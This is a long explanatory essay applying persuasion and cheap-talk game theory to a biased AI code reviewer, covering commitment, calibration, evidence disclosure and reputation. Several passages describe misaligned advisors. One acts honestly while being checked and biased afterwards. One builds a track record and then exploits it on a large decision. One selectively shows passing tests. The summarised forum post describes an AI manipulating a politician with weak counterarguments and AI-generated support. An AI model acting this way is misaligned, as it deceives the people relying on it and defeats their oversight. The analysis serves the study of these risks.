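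For b = 0.12, N(N − 1) must be below about 4.17, so two intervals are possible (2 × 1 = 2) but three are not (3 × 2 = 6). The first interval has length (1 − 0.48) ÷ 2 = 0.26, so the reviewer can say only whether ω is below or above 0.26. The developer gives the component to 13% of users if the reviewer says "below" and 63% if the reviewer says "above". When ω is exactly 0.26, the reviewer would like 38%, halfway between the two.

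Within an interval of length ℓ, the developer's average loss is ℓ² ÷ 12. Over both intervals it comes to (0.26³ + 0.74³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.035, compared with 1 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.083 without advice. So a biased reviewer that nothing binds still removes more than half of the developer's loss. *Truthful AI Advisors* gives the exact figures for four sizes of bias:

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Developer's loss |
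|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| No advice | 1 | 0.083 |

When the bias b is 0.25 or more, only one interval is possible, so the advice conveys no information. For smaller biases, the table shows the most that cheap talk can convey, but it may convey less because every smaller number of intervals is also an equilibrium.

### When commitment helps the recipient

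If the reviewer with b = 0.12 could commit to a policy, it would reveal everything. The developer chooses the average value of ω given what they have heard, so their errors average to zero. The reviewer's expected loss is therefore the developer's expected loss plus b², whatever the policy. The reviewer cannot change b², so it does best by reducing the developer's loss to zero. Commitment therefore benefits both sides, with the reviewer's own loss falling from about 0.050 to 0.014.

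Commitment can also hurt recipients. In the previous section, when each of the two teams lost 0.2 from the other's releases, a reviewer with commitment left both worse off than having no reviewer. If the reviewer had been unable to commit, neither team would have released, and both would have averaged 0.

### Do fixed weights bind an AI system?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can bind itself to a policy. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, assume that it can. In their model of competing AI providers, each provider commits to a "conversation rule" that determines how its system continues any conversation. They compare this to fixing a language model's weights (the numbers set by training) and then deploying it. *Truthful AI Advisors* argues instead that language models usually speak after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves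 to a policy that an outsider has verified.

Commitment depends on whether the rule that turns facts into messages was in place before the advisor learned the facts. Every advisor speaks after learning them, including one with commitment, so the timing of the message doesn't settle the question. An AI advisor's fixed weights go some way towards putting the rule in place beforehand.

But a fixed rule may still not deserve trust. If the reviewer's weights make it work out, for each component, which answer is most likely to produce a release, it will write "release" for all 1,000 components, even if those weights never change. Freezing such weights only commits the reviewer to behaving like an advisor without commitment.

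The two papers also differ in who the strategist is. For Collina and colleagues, it is mainly the company, which can compare several versions of its model before deployment and choose the one that will get the response it prefers from developers. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, it is the model itself, during a conversation. A company may therefore be able to commit to a policy even when its model cannot. The company's commitment is useful to developers only if they know the policy and can tell when it changes.

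Users know the advisor's rule only indirectly. Collina and colleagues say that a user observes the rule by knowing which product they are using and how it has answered them and others in the past. That record is informative only while the rule stays the same. If the company can replace the weights without announcing it, the developer may be relying on the record of a reviewer that has since been replaced. A dated version that the company promises not to alter is better evidence of commitment than a product name, though the developer still has to trust the promise or be able to check it.

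Hidden prompts create a similar problem even if the weights never change. A company can place instructions the user does not see before the user's question, and the same weights can follow very different policies under different instructions. In the experiments in *Truthful AI Advisors*, described below, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed almost all its information under ordinary instructions but mostly reported intervals when the prompt specified how many to use. Collina and colleagues allow for part of this, since their conversation rule covers the whole deployed system, including the provider's safety layer. The weights and everything the company has put around them therefore have to stay fixed.

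Repeated querying favours the developer. The 3/7 policy must choose at random which unready components pass. If that randomness comes from a language model's random choice of words, the developer can ask again in a new conversation. A ready component gets "release" every time, while an unready one gets it with probability 3/7 on each try. The developer's belief that the component is ready is 0.5 after one "release", 0.70 after two, and 0.97 after five. A developer who insists on five in a row releases about 310 components in 1,000, of which 10 are unready, and averages 0.29 out of a possible 0.3.

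The reviewer can prevent this by basing its answer on a fixed feature of the component instead of chance. For example, it could pass the unready components whose faults lie in certain modules, as long as these make up 3/7 of all unready components and the developer cannot spot the pattern. Asking again about a component then produces the same answer. Repeated querying therefore exposes a policy that relies on fresh randomness, but not one that misleads consistently.

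Each side of the dispute is right about only some AI systems. The model with commitment is a close fit when a developer uses a frozen version of the AI, controls the full prompt and can test the AI on components whose state they already know. If the company can change the product at any time, the developer's situation is closer to cheap talk. Most of the interesting cases are somewhere between these two.

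### When the recipient sees only how often the advisor says yes

A reviewer that abandoned the 3/7 policy and recommended everything would be easy to catch, because its share of "release" recommendations would jump from 60% to 100%. It might do better to break its promise while keeping the share at 60%. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study an advisor whose recipient can see how often each message occurs but not how the advisor produces it. They call a policy credible if the advisor cannot gain by switching to another policy with the same message frequencies.

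The first example is a used-car seller with the same prior and threshold as in the release decision, so the best policy with commitment again passes all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones. The seller earns 2 from any sale, but an unsold good car is worth 1 to them and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. They therefore do better by failing and keeping every good car and passing 6/7 of the bad ones. The buyer doesn't notice the change because the pass rate is still 60%, but a buyer who foresees it never buys.

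In Lin and Liu's second example, a school recommends students to an employer. The numbers are the same as before, except that the school earns 2 when the employer hires a strong student and 1 when it hires a weak one. Recommending weak students in place of strong ones would now reduce the school's earnings, so the 3/7 policy is credible and the school loses nothing by being unable to commit. Lin and Liu show that, in general, credibility depends on whether the advisor's gain from a "yes" rises or falls with the quality the recipient cares about.

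The reviewer in the release example falls between the seller and the school, because it gains 1 from any release and so neither gains nor loses by swapping components. Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible when the advisor's payoff does not depend on the state, so the full 60% is again possible. But "credible" here means only that the reviewer would gain nothing by cheating, and it would lose nothing either. If it cheated as the seller does, the developer would release 600 unready components in every 1,000, and its payoff would average −0.6.

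A small change in the reviewer's goals would break the tie. Suppose its training gave it slightly more credit for a faulty release, perhaps because faults lead to more paid repair work. The reviewer would then gain slightly from each swap, and a developer who knew this would ignore its recommendations. If complaints about faulty releases counted slightly against the reviewer, it would lose from each swap and so would keep to the 3/7 policy. A developer who can monitor only the overall rate of "release" recommendations therefore needs to know whether the reviewer gains more from faulty releases or sound ones.

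The same test can also rule out advice that would have been fully honest. Lin and Liu consider a market in which only sellers know the quality of their goods. A seller who could commit to a policy would reveal the quality perfectly, because this earns the most profit. But if buyers see only how often the seller sends each message, the seller cannot credibly tell them anything useful.

### When the advisor keeps its promise only some of the time

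An advisor can also be bound to its policy with only some probability. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models an advisor that announces a policy, which generates the recipient's message with probability χ. Otherwise the advisor chooses the message freely, and the recipient cannot tell which has happened. For an AI reviewer, χ could be the probability that the company has left the tested version in place.

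Applying this to the release decision gives a sharp cut-off. Whenever the reviewer is free to choose, it says "release", so a share 1 − χ of unready components pass whatever the announced policy says. Even if that policy is perfectly honest, the developer will follow "release" only if

0.3 ≥ 0.7(1 − χ),

which means that χ must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. Above that level the reviewer can still get all of its 60%. It simply announces a stricter policy to make up for the cases where it will not keep to it. With χ = 0.8, for example, it promises to pass only 2/7 of unready components, and the true share comes out at 3/7 as before. Just below 4/7, the developer releases nothing.

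Lipnowski and his co-authors call such a drop a "collapse of trust". They prove that any advisor who can benefit from commitment faces a collapse at some prior and some level of credibility. A collapse rarely happens very close to full commitment, so a very small doubt about whether the policy is still in force usually does the advisor little harm.

A little doubt can even help the recipient. In the paper's main example, a government wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the central bank publishes a report on it. The firm can invest 2, 1 or 0. Investing 2 earns it 1 in a good economy and loses it 1 in a bad one, while investing 1 earns it 3/4 or loses it 1/4. A fully independent bank publishes a report that only partly reveals the state of the economy, which leads the firm to invest 2 half the time and 1 otherwise. The firm earns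 1/4 on average, the same as it would without the report.

If the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the firm no longer trusts good news from a blurred report. The government's best response is to order a fully honest one. The firm then invests 2 after good news and nothing after bad news, and its average profit rises to 1/3. If the bank's independence falls any further, the firm ignores the report and earns 1/4 again. So the firm does best when the bank is somewhat unreliable, because the government then has to compensate with a more honest report. The developer in the release example gets no such benefit, because "hold" is already fully informative and the reviewer has no more bad news to reveal.

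Lipnowski and colleagues report a result by the economist Daehong Min, who studies Crawford and Sobel's standard example, in which the advice is about a position on a scale. Min shows that both the advisor and the recipient gain when the chance that the advisor can commit to a policy rises above zero.

Another approach is to limit the advisor to promises that are easier to keep. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) considers only policies that never require the advisor to send a message it likes less than saying nothing. The 3/7 policy qualifies, because "hold" and silence both lead to no release. Full revelation by the reviewer with b = 0.12 fails this test because the reviewer sometimes prefers silence. If the right share is 0.3, for example, the reviewer wants 0.42, and the developer would choose 0.3 if told the truth but 0.5 after silence, which is closer to 0.42.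 The reviewer prefers silence whenever ω is between 0.26 and 0.5, which is about a quarter of cases. Ruling out such policies removes the most obvious reason to break a promise, but not every reason, since under the 3/7 policy the reviewer would still rather say "release" than "hold".

### Known motives and more than one option

An advisor that cares only about the decision, and whose preferences everyone knows, can sometimes be persuasive without committing to a policy. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that this depends on the options available. When a think tank always wants a lawmaker to pass the single reform under discussion, its advice has no influence, just as in the release decision, but it can have some when there are two or more reforms.

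Suppose the developer has two components, each ready with probability 0.3 independently of the other, and can release at most one. The reviewer wants a release but doesn't care which. It can truthfully name the better component, choosing at random if they are equally good. It has no reason to lie, because either answer leads to a release. The named component is ready unless both are unready, so the probability that it is ready is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. This is just above the threshold, so the developer always releases the named component.

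The reviewer has gone from no influence to complete influence without any commitment. The developer averages only 0.02, and 49% of the releases are faulty. Lipnowski and Ravid find the same pattern for a seller who has many products and wants to sell any of them. The seller's best cheap talk is to name the best product. A developer should therefore be careful when a reviewer turns the question "should this be released?" into "which of these should be released?", because advice that would have had no credibility under the first question gains it under the second.

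An advisor that can't bind itself to a policy is harder to believe when it prefers one option. In the think-tank example, one of two reforms is good, each with probability 1/2, and the lawmaker passes a reform only if they are at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first passes and 0 if neither does. If the lawmaker believed everything the think tank said, the think tank would always recommend the second reform.

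The solution is to make the tempting message less convincing. The think tank recommends the second reform whenever it is good and in a third of the cases when it is not. After that recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure the reform is good and follows the advice half the time. The think tank then gets an average of 1 from recommending either reform, so it has no reason to misreport. If it could commit, it could make recommendations in the same way and the lawmaker would follow all of them, which would raise its average to 5/3. The lawmaker is indifferent between following and refusing in the cases where they refuse, so the whole loss from being unable to commit falls on the think tank.

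Lipnowski and Ravid's general result adapts the concave envelope from the previous section. An advisor with commitment can join any two points on the graph of its payoff against the recipient's belief. With cheap talk, all its messages must give it the same payoff, so it can join only points at the same height. The resulting lower curve is called the quasiconcave envelope, and the gap between the two curves is the value of commitment to the advisor. In the release decision, the height at the prior is 0.6 with commitment and 0 with cheap talk. With finitely many states and actions, at almost every prior, either cheap talk already gets the advisor its best possible outcome or commitment would help it.

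These results depend heavily on knowing the advisor's motives. In the think-tank case, the lawmaker has to refuse just often enough to cancel out the think tank's preference, which requires knowing what that preference is. If the developer with two components did not know which one the reviewer secretly favoured, they might learn from the answer "A" only that it favoured A. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in a well-known version of the model with many dimensions, no informative communication is possible once the recipient is uncertain about the advisor's payoffs. Developers have this uncertainty when they do not know what training has led their AI reviewer to favour.

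### What language models do when a prompt gives them a bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* put language models in the reviewer's place in the game with a scale. Each prompt gave the model a true state between 0 and 1, a bias and the payoff rules, and asked for one short message to the recipient. The researchers first registered a plan for 12,000 messages from four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added further prompts and four models that reason at length before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3), which brought the total to 39,569 calls. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16% of its replies broke the required format.

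The models revealed far more than the theory predicts for a self-interested advisor. On a measure where 1 means that the messages reveal the state fully and 0 means that they reveal nothing, the averages were:

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported the true number plus their bias instead of becoming vague. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff or stressed honesty.

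A recipient who knows the bias can undo this exaggeration by subtracting the bias, and so learn the state exactly. Even a developer who took every number at face value, and treated anything above 1 as 1, would lose only about 0.013 on average at b = 0.12, less than the 0.035 they would lose in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. But nearly all of their decisions would be too high by the full 0.12, which is what the reviewer wanted.

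When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the reasoning models gave the strategic answer, a correct interval, in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. To test whether the reasoning models were calculating the intervals or just following the prompt, the researchers also gave them an impossible number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated a true equilibrium interval in 9% to 35% of messages, despite this instruction. No other model did so in more than 2%. Even a correct answer might come from memory, since the formula is standard and was probably in the training data.

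An error in the analysis nearly hid this result. The original software took the first number in each message as the model's estimate, so it read "Interval 7" as the number 7. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval answer in 80% of its messages, but the software reported only two intervals. The researchers found the mistake by checking the text of the messages.

The models' openness is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because being vague would not have helped them. The recipient was a statistical program that the researchers had fitted to each model's messages and the true states. It therefore knew the model's policy, as a recipient does when the advisor has commitment, and full revelation is the advisor's best choice against such a recipient. Hints about the equilibrium increased the models' losses in 29 of 32 comparisons. The prompts did not explain how the recipient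 would read the messages, so the models may have been open for some other reason. But the experiment cannot show what they would do in a case like the release decision, where hiding some of the truth would benefit the advisor. *Truthful AI Advisors* proposes testing such a case as the next experiment.

### Advisors that learn from reward

A language model in that experiment gained nothing from the payoff in its prompt. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an advisor that learns from its payoffs. It uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how well each message has worked in each state and increasingly chooses the ones that have worked best. The paper's example is a rental platform that suggests prices to its hosts. The recipient knows the algorithm's current policy and always responds in the best way, but doesn't try to influence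 what it learns.

When the two sides want the same thing, the algorithm learns to communicate well even if its messages are uninformative at first. A message that happens to appear slightly more often in one state moves the recipient slightly towards the right action for that state. This raises the payoff, so the algorithm uses the message more often in that state. In the simulations, which had 21 possible states, it always achieved at least 98% of the benefit of full revelation. It never reached 100% because it has to keep trying messages at random. The recipient allows for this by responding cautiously, and the algorithm learns to exaggerate to compensate.

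With a bias, the algorithm never settles. Calvano and his co-authors prove that it cannot converge on any of the equilibria in Crawford and Sobel's model once the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it used only one or a few messages for all of the highest states. For lower states, its messages nearly revealed the state, but their meanings kept changing. The algorithm gradually began to use a higher state's message for each state, until the recipient caught on and that message lost its old meaning. Both sides still did better on average than in the best equilibrium. This fits the earlier calculation, in which anything that reduces the recipient's loss also reduces the advisor's.

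The algorithm gets this result without commitment. When it tries a new message, the recipient cannot tell that it is experimenting and does not respond to the change in policy, so the algorithm never learns what it would gain by committing to a policy. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a company might therefore prefer to leave its recommendations to a learning algorithm, even if it could work out the best equilibrium itself. They also expect the advice to become less informative if recipients learn more slowly than the algorithm, which could easily happen when people use a system that changes often.

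Neither experiment can show what a model with its own aims would do. *Truthful AI Advisors* gave models their bias in a sentence of the prompt, so its results show how they handle an assigned conflict of interest, not one they acquired in training. The Q-learning advisor pursues its payoff, but it cannot reason about the recipient, recognise a test or give up a gain now for a larger one later. In both experiments, the recipient also knew the advisor's current policy. A model that aimed to keep its influence could hide its policy, for example by adding nothing to its estimates while the developer was checking them and 0.12 afterwards.

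## Testing the advisor's claims with evidence and a track record

A developer can test the reviewer's claims without knowing its policy by asking for proof, comparing its forecasts with what happens later, or looking at how its past advice turned out. Each test stops some kinds of deception, but a reviewer that favors release can pass every test and still steer the developer.

### Evidence that the reviewer can withhold but not forge

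*Signaling Games* (2007) gives the example of a doctor's diplomas. The doctor doesn't have to display all of them, but patients can reasonably assume that the ones on the wall are genuine. Test logs can work the same way for an AI software reviewer, if the AI can withhold a failed result but cannot change it to a pass.

When the developer knows the reviewer has evidence, the reviewer gains nothing by hiding it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed this in 1981, with an argument called unravelling. Suppose again that the developer chooses what share of users gets the component, and that the right share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The reviewer always wants a larger share, and this time it holds a certificate stating the right share. If the developer responded to silence by choosing the average, 0.5, the reviewer would show every certificate above 0.5.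 Silence would then mean a figure below 0.5, so the developer would choose 0.25, and the reviewer would start showing certificates between 0.25 and 0.5. The same reasoning repeats until the reviewer shows every certificate and the developer treats silence as a sign that the right share is 0.

Proof also solves the original release problem. At a prior of 0.3, 300 of every 1,000 components are ready. The reviewer proves this for each of the 300, and the developer releases only those. The developer gets the full 0.3 without having to know the reviewer's policy.

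Unravelling fails when the advisor may have no evidence, as Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985. Silence then has an innocent explanation. Hiding bad news is useful only if the developer would otherwise release, so suppose that 70% of components are ready. Without advice, the developer releases everything and averages 0.4. The reviewer holds proof of the component's state, good or bad, with probability q. It shows proof that a component is ready and hides proof that it isn't. All the unready components therefore lead to silence, along with the ready ones for which it has no proof:

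P(ready | silence) = 0.7(1 − q) ÷ (0.7(1 − q) + 0.3)

| Chance that the reviewer holds proof | P(ready) after silence | Releases per 1,000 | Of which not ready | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 700 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 560 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.40 |

If the reviewer has proof about 80% of components, its silence is suspicious enough that the developer holds the component. If the share is 30%, the developer releases after silence and gains nothing from having a reviewer, even though the reviewer has proof against 90 of the 300 unready components. The developer's response to silence changes at 4/7, or about 57%.

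Suspicion can also hurt the reviewer, which cannot commit to reporting bad news. At 80%, a reviewer that could commit to showing every proof would get 760 releases instead of 560, because the developer would then take its silence to mean that it had no proof. The developer would also do better, averaging 0.64 instead of 0.56.

When certificates show figures on a scale, unravelling fails gradually as the reviewer becomes less likely to have one. If the reviewer has a certificate with probability q, it hides every figure below √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)). This threshold is 0.31 when q is 80%, and even when q is 99%, the reviewer still hides figures below 0.09.

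A developer can learn more from a reviewer's silence by asking for something the reviewer is sure to have, such as the results of tests chosen in advance. Otherwise the reviewer can run many tests and show only the passes. Suppose a ready component passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unready one with probability 0.5. If the developer names five tests and the component passes them all, the probability that it is ready rises from 0.3 to 0.89. But if the reviewer runs 20 tests and shows five genuine passes, the probability stays at about 0.30, because more than 99% of unready components pass at least five tests out of 20.

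### Forecasts that match the frequencies

The advisor can't prove some claims by the time the developer has to decide, such as that a component will run for a year without failing. The developer can instead ask for a probability and track how accurate the advisor's forecasts are over time. Forecasts are calibrated if events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies a recipient who takes an expert's forecasts at face value as long as they pass a calibration test, and penalises the expert whenever they don't. This recipient doesn't need a prior or knowledge of the expert's policy, but does need to learn each outcome afterwards.

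For a yes-or-no event, the test groups the past T forecasts by their value f. If the expert made forecast f on N_f occasions, and the event happened in a share s_f of them, the calibration error is

Σ_f (N_f ÷ T) × |s_f − f|.

Jain and Perchet illustrate this with a place where each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. In their ten-day example, a forecaster who says only 60% or 40% also passes, because it rains on three of the five "60%" days and two of the five "40%" days. One who says 100% or 0% fails, because it rains on only four of the five "100%" days. The test therefore rejects overconfident forecasts but accepts ones that are vaguer than they could be.

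In the original release decision, the reviewer can steer the developer with vague forecasts alone. Out of 1,000 components, it gives a 50% chance of being ready to all 300 that are ready and 300 that are not, and a 0% chance to the other 400. Half of the components rated 50% are ready and none of those rated 0% are, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The developer releases the 600 components rated 50%, the same number as under the reviewer's best policy with commitment.

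Jain and Perchet prove that this holds generally when events follow a process with stable long-run frequencies, the expert knows the true probability each time, and the penalty for failing the test is large enough. The expert's best long-run average payoff then equals what an advisor who can commit in advance to a reporting rule could get in a one-off persuasion problem in which the states are the honest forecasts.

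The proof uses the fact that, for a forecast of 50% to be right half the time, the true probabilities behind it must average 50%. The expert can therefore give the same forecast in high- and low-probability cases, but cannot change their average. This is the same choice an advisor faces when picking a recommendation policy. The expert could sometimes fail the test on purpose to make the remaining cases more favourable, but the gain is at most proportional to the number of failures, so a large enough penalty outweighs it. The expert reaches the maximum by using the best policy from the persuasion problem every time.

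A reviewer that cannot commit therefore regains all the influence it lost in the previous section. But calibrated forecasts give the developer some protection. A developer who relies on them averages 0, while one who wrongly believed that the reviewer was bound by the 3/7 policy averaged −0.4. Jain and Perchet show that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts could not have done better in the long run by choosing any other fixed response to each forecast.

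An expert can also gain from vagueness without wanting any particular decision. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, a financial platform knows that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones make users spend longer on the platform looking for more information. For some values of these two benefits, the calibrated forecasts that serve the platform best are 15% and 85%. It keeps them calibrated by giving the high forecast when the chance is low, or the low forecast when the chance is high, one time in nine.

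Passing a calibration test is weak evidence that the expert knows anything. If 30% of components are ready, a reviewer that said 30% for every component without looking at it would be perfectly calibrated. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone with no knowledge can pass a calibration test whatever events occur. Steering is harder without knowledge, because if an ignorant reviewer labelled some components "50%", only about 30% of them would be ready, and it would fail the test.

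A developer who sees only forecasts of 50% and 0% cannot tell whether the reviewer is hiding something or doesn't know, but a quick test of their own can help. If the test is right 60% of the time and the reviewer hasn't taken it into account, then among the components forecast at 50%, 60% of those that pass are ready, compared with 40% of those that fail. By releasing only the ones that pass, the developer averages 0.06 instead of 0. A calibration test alone gives the reviewer no reason to be more precise, but a scoring rule, which a later section explains, can reward it for precision.

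Any practical test also has to tolerate some error. After a single forecast of 80%, the event either happens or doesn't, so even an honest forecaster is off by at least 20 points. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a forecaster can best use a fixed error tolerance when its payoff depends only on how the recipient responds. The forecaster's best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report those in between exactly.

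In the release decision, the reviewer benefits only from overstating the chance that a component is ready. If it forecasts 50% for a share r of components, including all the ready ones, its calibration error is 0.5r − 0.3. A tolerance of ε therefore lets it secure the release of a share 0.6 + 2ε of components. With a tolerance of 0.05, the developer releases 700 components in 1,000, of which 400 are not ready, and its average payoff is −0.1 per component. A developer who knows the tolerance can avoid this loss by releasing only when the forecast is about 58% or higher.

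Only 43% of those "50%" components are ready, but the developer needs a record of about 200 of them to distinguish that seven-point gap clearly from chance. Even then, the gap doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. Feng and Tang point out that neural networks often show the same pattern, making forecasts that are too extreme at both ends.

The developer could also ignore the stated probabilities and learn from experience which response to each message has worked best. Jain and Perchet construct a case in which an expert does even better against such a learner. The expert uses the messages "low" and "high" honestly for the first half of the game, then swaps them. The learner's accumulated experience changes slowly, so for most of the second half they choose actions that fit neither the old meaning nor the new one. The expert averages about 2.55, compared with 2 under the calibration test.

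The swap would not help the reviewer in the release decision. A developer who follows "release" advice only while it has done more good than harm overall will stop once faulty releases outnumber sound ones, so the total stays at or below 600 in 1,000. This limit depends on every release having the same stakes.

### Reputation when the stakes vary

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies how someone decides whether to trust an advisor whose motives they don't know. The advisor can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and useful advice. An advisor with bad motives can do this too, and then exploit its reputation at an opportune moment.

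How much a good record proves depends on what a misaligned advisor would have done. Let λ be the alignment probability, the developer's probability that the reviewer is on their side and reports truthfully. Let h be the chance that a misaligned reviewer would have given the same good advice. After the developer sees that the advice was good, the alignment probability becomes

λ ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)h).

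If h is 1, the alignment probability never changes, however long the record is. If h is 0.9, ten pieces of good advice raise that probability from 0.6 to 0.81.

A correct "release" for a ready component doesn't show that the reviewer is impartial, because a reviewer that wants releases would also have recommended it. A correct "hold" is better evidence because it goes against what such a reviewer wants. But the reviewer may be recommending the hold to earn trust that will help it get a more important release approved.

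Suppose the developer must decide now whether to release an ordinary component, and later whether to release one with gains and losses 20 times as large. Each is ready with probability 0.3. A misaligned reviewer has no reputation to protect at the second decision, so it recommends release whether or not the component is ready. The developer will then follow a "release" recommendation only if λ is at least 4/7, the same cut-off as for the reviewer in the previous section that followed an honest policy only some of the time.

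If the alignment probability starts at 0.6, a misaligned reviewer can wait. It honestly says "hold" if the ordinary component is unready, and the developer learns nothing because an aligned reviewer would have said the same. The developer then follows its advice on the large decision. The probability that the reviewer is misaligned and the large component is faulty is 0.28. The developer gains only 0.4 on average from advice on the large decision, compared with 6 from a reviewer they could trust completely.

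If the alignment probability starts at 0.4, waiting is not enough for a misaligned reviewer. Suppose the ordinary component is unready. If a misaligned reviewer always said "hold", the probability would stay at 0.4 and the developer would ignore the reviewer's later advice. If it always said "release", an honest "hold" would prove that a reviewer was aligned, so a misaligned reviewer would do better to say "hold" too. In the stable outcome, the misaligned reviewer lies half the time, and an honest "hold" raises the alignment probability to 4/7. The developer then follows a "release" on the large decision one time in 20, which makes waiting worth no more to the misaligned reviewer than lying at once. Honest advice is evidence of good motives here because a misaligned reviewer has an incentive to lie.

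Relying on a misaligned reviewer can be worthwhile for a time. Suppose it gives honest advice on 50 ordinary components, worth 0.3 each, or 15 in total. The developer should still put the probability that the reviewer is aligned at 0.4, but takes the record as proof of honesty and follows its advice on one large decision. This loses the developer 0.12 times the stakes on average, or 2.4 if the stakes are 20. The expected loss exceeds the 15 gained earlier only if the stakes are above 125.

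People in experiments also give up short-term gains to stay credible. In *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders advised followers on whether to invest in a joint venture. The leaders had private information about the returns and often benefited more from investment than the followers did. To protect their credibility, leaders sometimes refrained from recommending investments that could have been profitable for them.

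The same concern can distort the advice of a reviewer that shares the developer's goals. If a misaligned reviewer would recommend release, an aligned one may recommend holding a ready component so that the developer will believe it later. The developer then loses a good release.

### Trusting an AI system that is usually right

The 2026 forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that if an AI system has been right many times, it is in the interest of politicians who rely on it to believe it. The main question is then whether they will notice the rare false claim at all. The post argues that people are therefore wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch.

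In the post's example, an AI system tries to make a politician distrust a longtime adviser. The politician once dismissed the system's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the system warns that the adviser is secretly working against the politician. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents support the claim, but both come largely from AI. When the politician asks for the other side, the system supplies the weakest counterarguments available.

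A politician who rejects every surprising claim from an AI system can lose a lot of good advice while avoiding few lies. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the system's 1,000 claims are lies, and that the politician finds 55 claims surprising, five of which are lies. Rejecting all 55 would avoid five lies but lose 50 good pieces of advice, and the politician would still accept the other five lies. This makes sense only if a lie does more than ten times as much harm as a surprising truth does good.

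Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence than it seems if they share an origin. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 5%, and each source is three times as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false. Support from six independent sources would raise the probability to 97%, but one source repeated six times would raise it only to 14%.

The post's argument applies only to AI systems that outperform people at every remote job and make AI research 100 times faster. It assumes that these systems are trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, that training has failed to prevent this, and that nobody has taken precautions. The author expects such systems to persuade most people of slightly crazy claims, but doubts that they could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. The author also leaves open whether competing AI systems would expose each other's lies, and admits offering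 little support for the idea that selective emphasis would often be enough without outright lying.

One reader replied that AI systems would be in much the same position as human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. These advisers have influence but have not been fatal to democracies. The reader expected worse only if decision makers could no longer follow the issues and had to defer almost completely. The author answered that human advisers could not influence so many decision makers at once, and that the people they advised still did most of the thinking about what was true. The reader accepted that the temptation to defer would be strong with more capable systems, but attributed this to their competence rather than their skill at persuasion.

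The reader's description fits the theory better than the post's title does. The misaligned reviewer in the previous example needed only a good record and a large decision on which the developer could not check its advice, not rhetorical skill. The comparison with human advisers is reassuring as long as decision makers keep sources of information that the AI system does not control.

### How well experts and models judge technical advice

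The developer can use a track record only if they can eventually tell good advice from bad. For advice about research, that may take years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

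Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated expert accuracy at 77% for the remaining 92 pairs.

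That figure applies to the pairs the researchers found clearest, and "accuracy" here means agreement with another expert, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. The most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. More careful reading would not settle either of the last two kinds of disagreement.

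AI models did worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 60% at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort, while the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs written for the same question. An advisor could exploit this bias to win an AI judge's approval by echoing the wording of the request.

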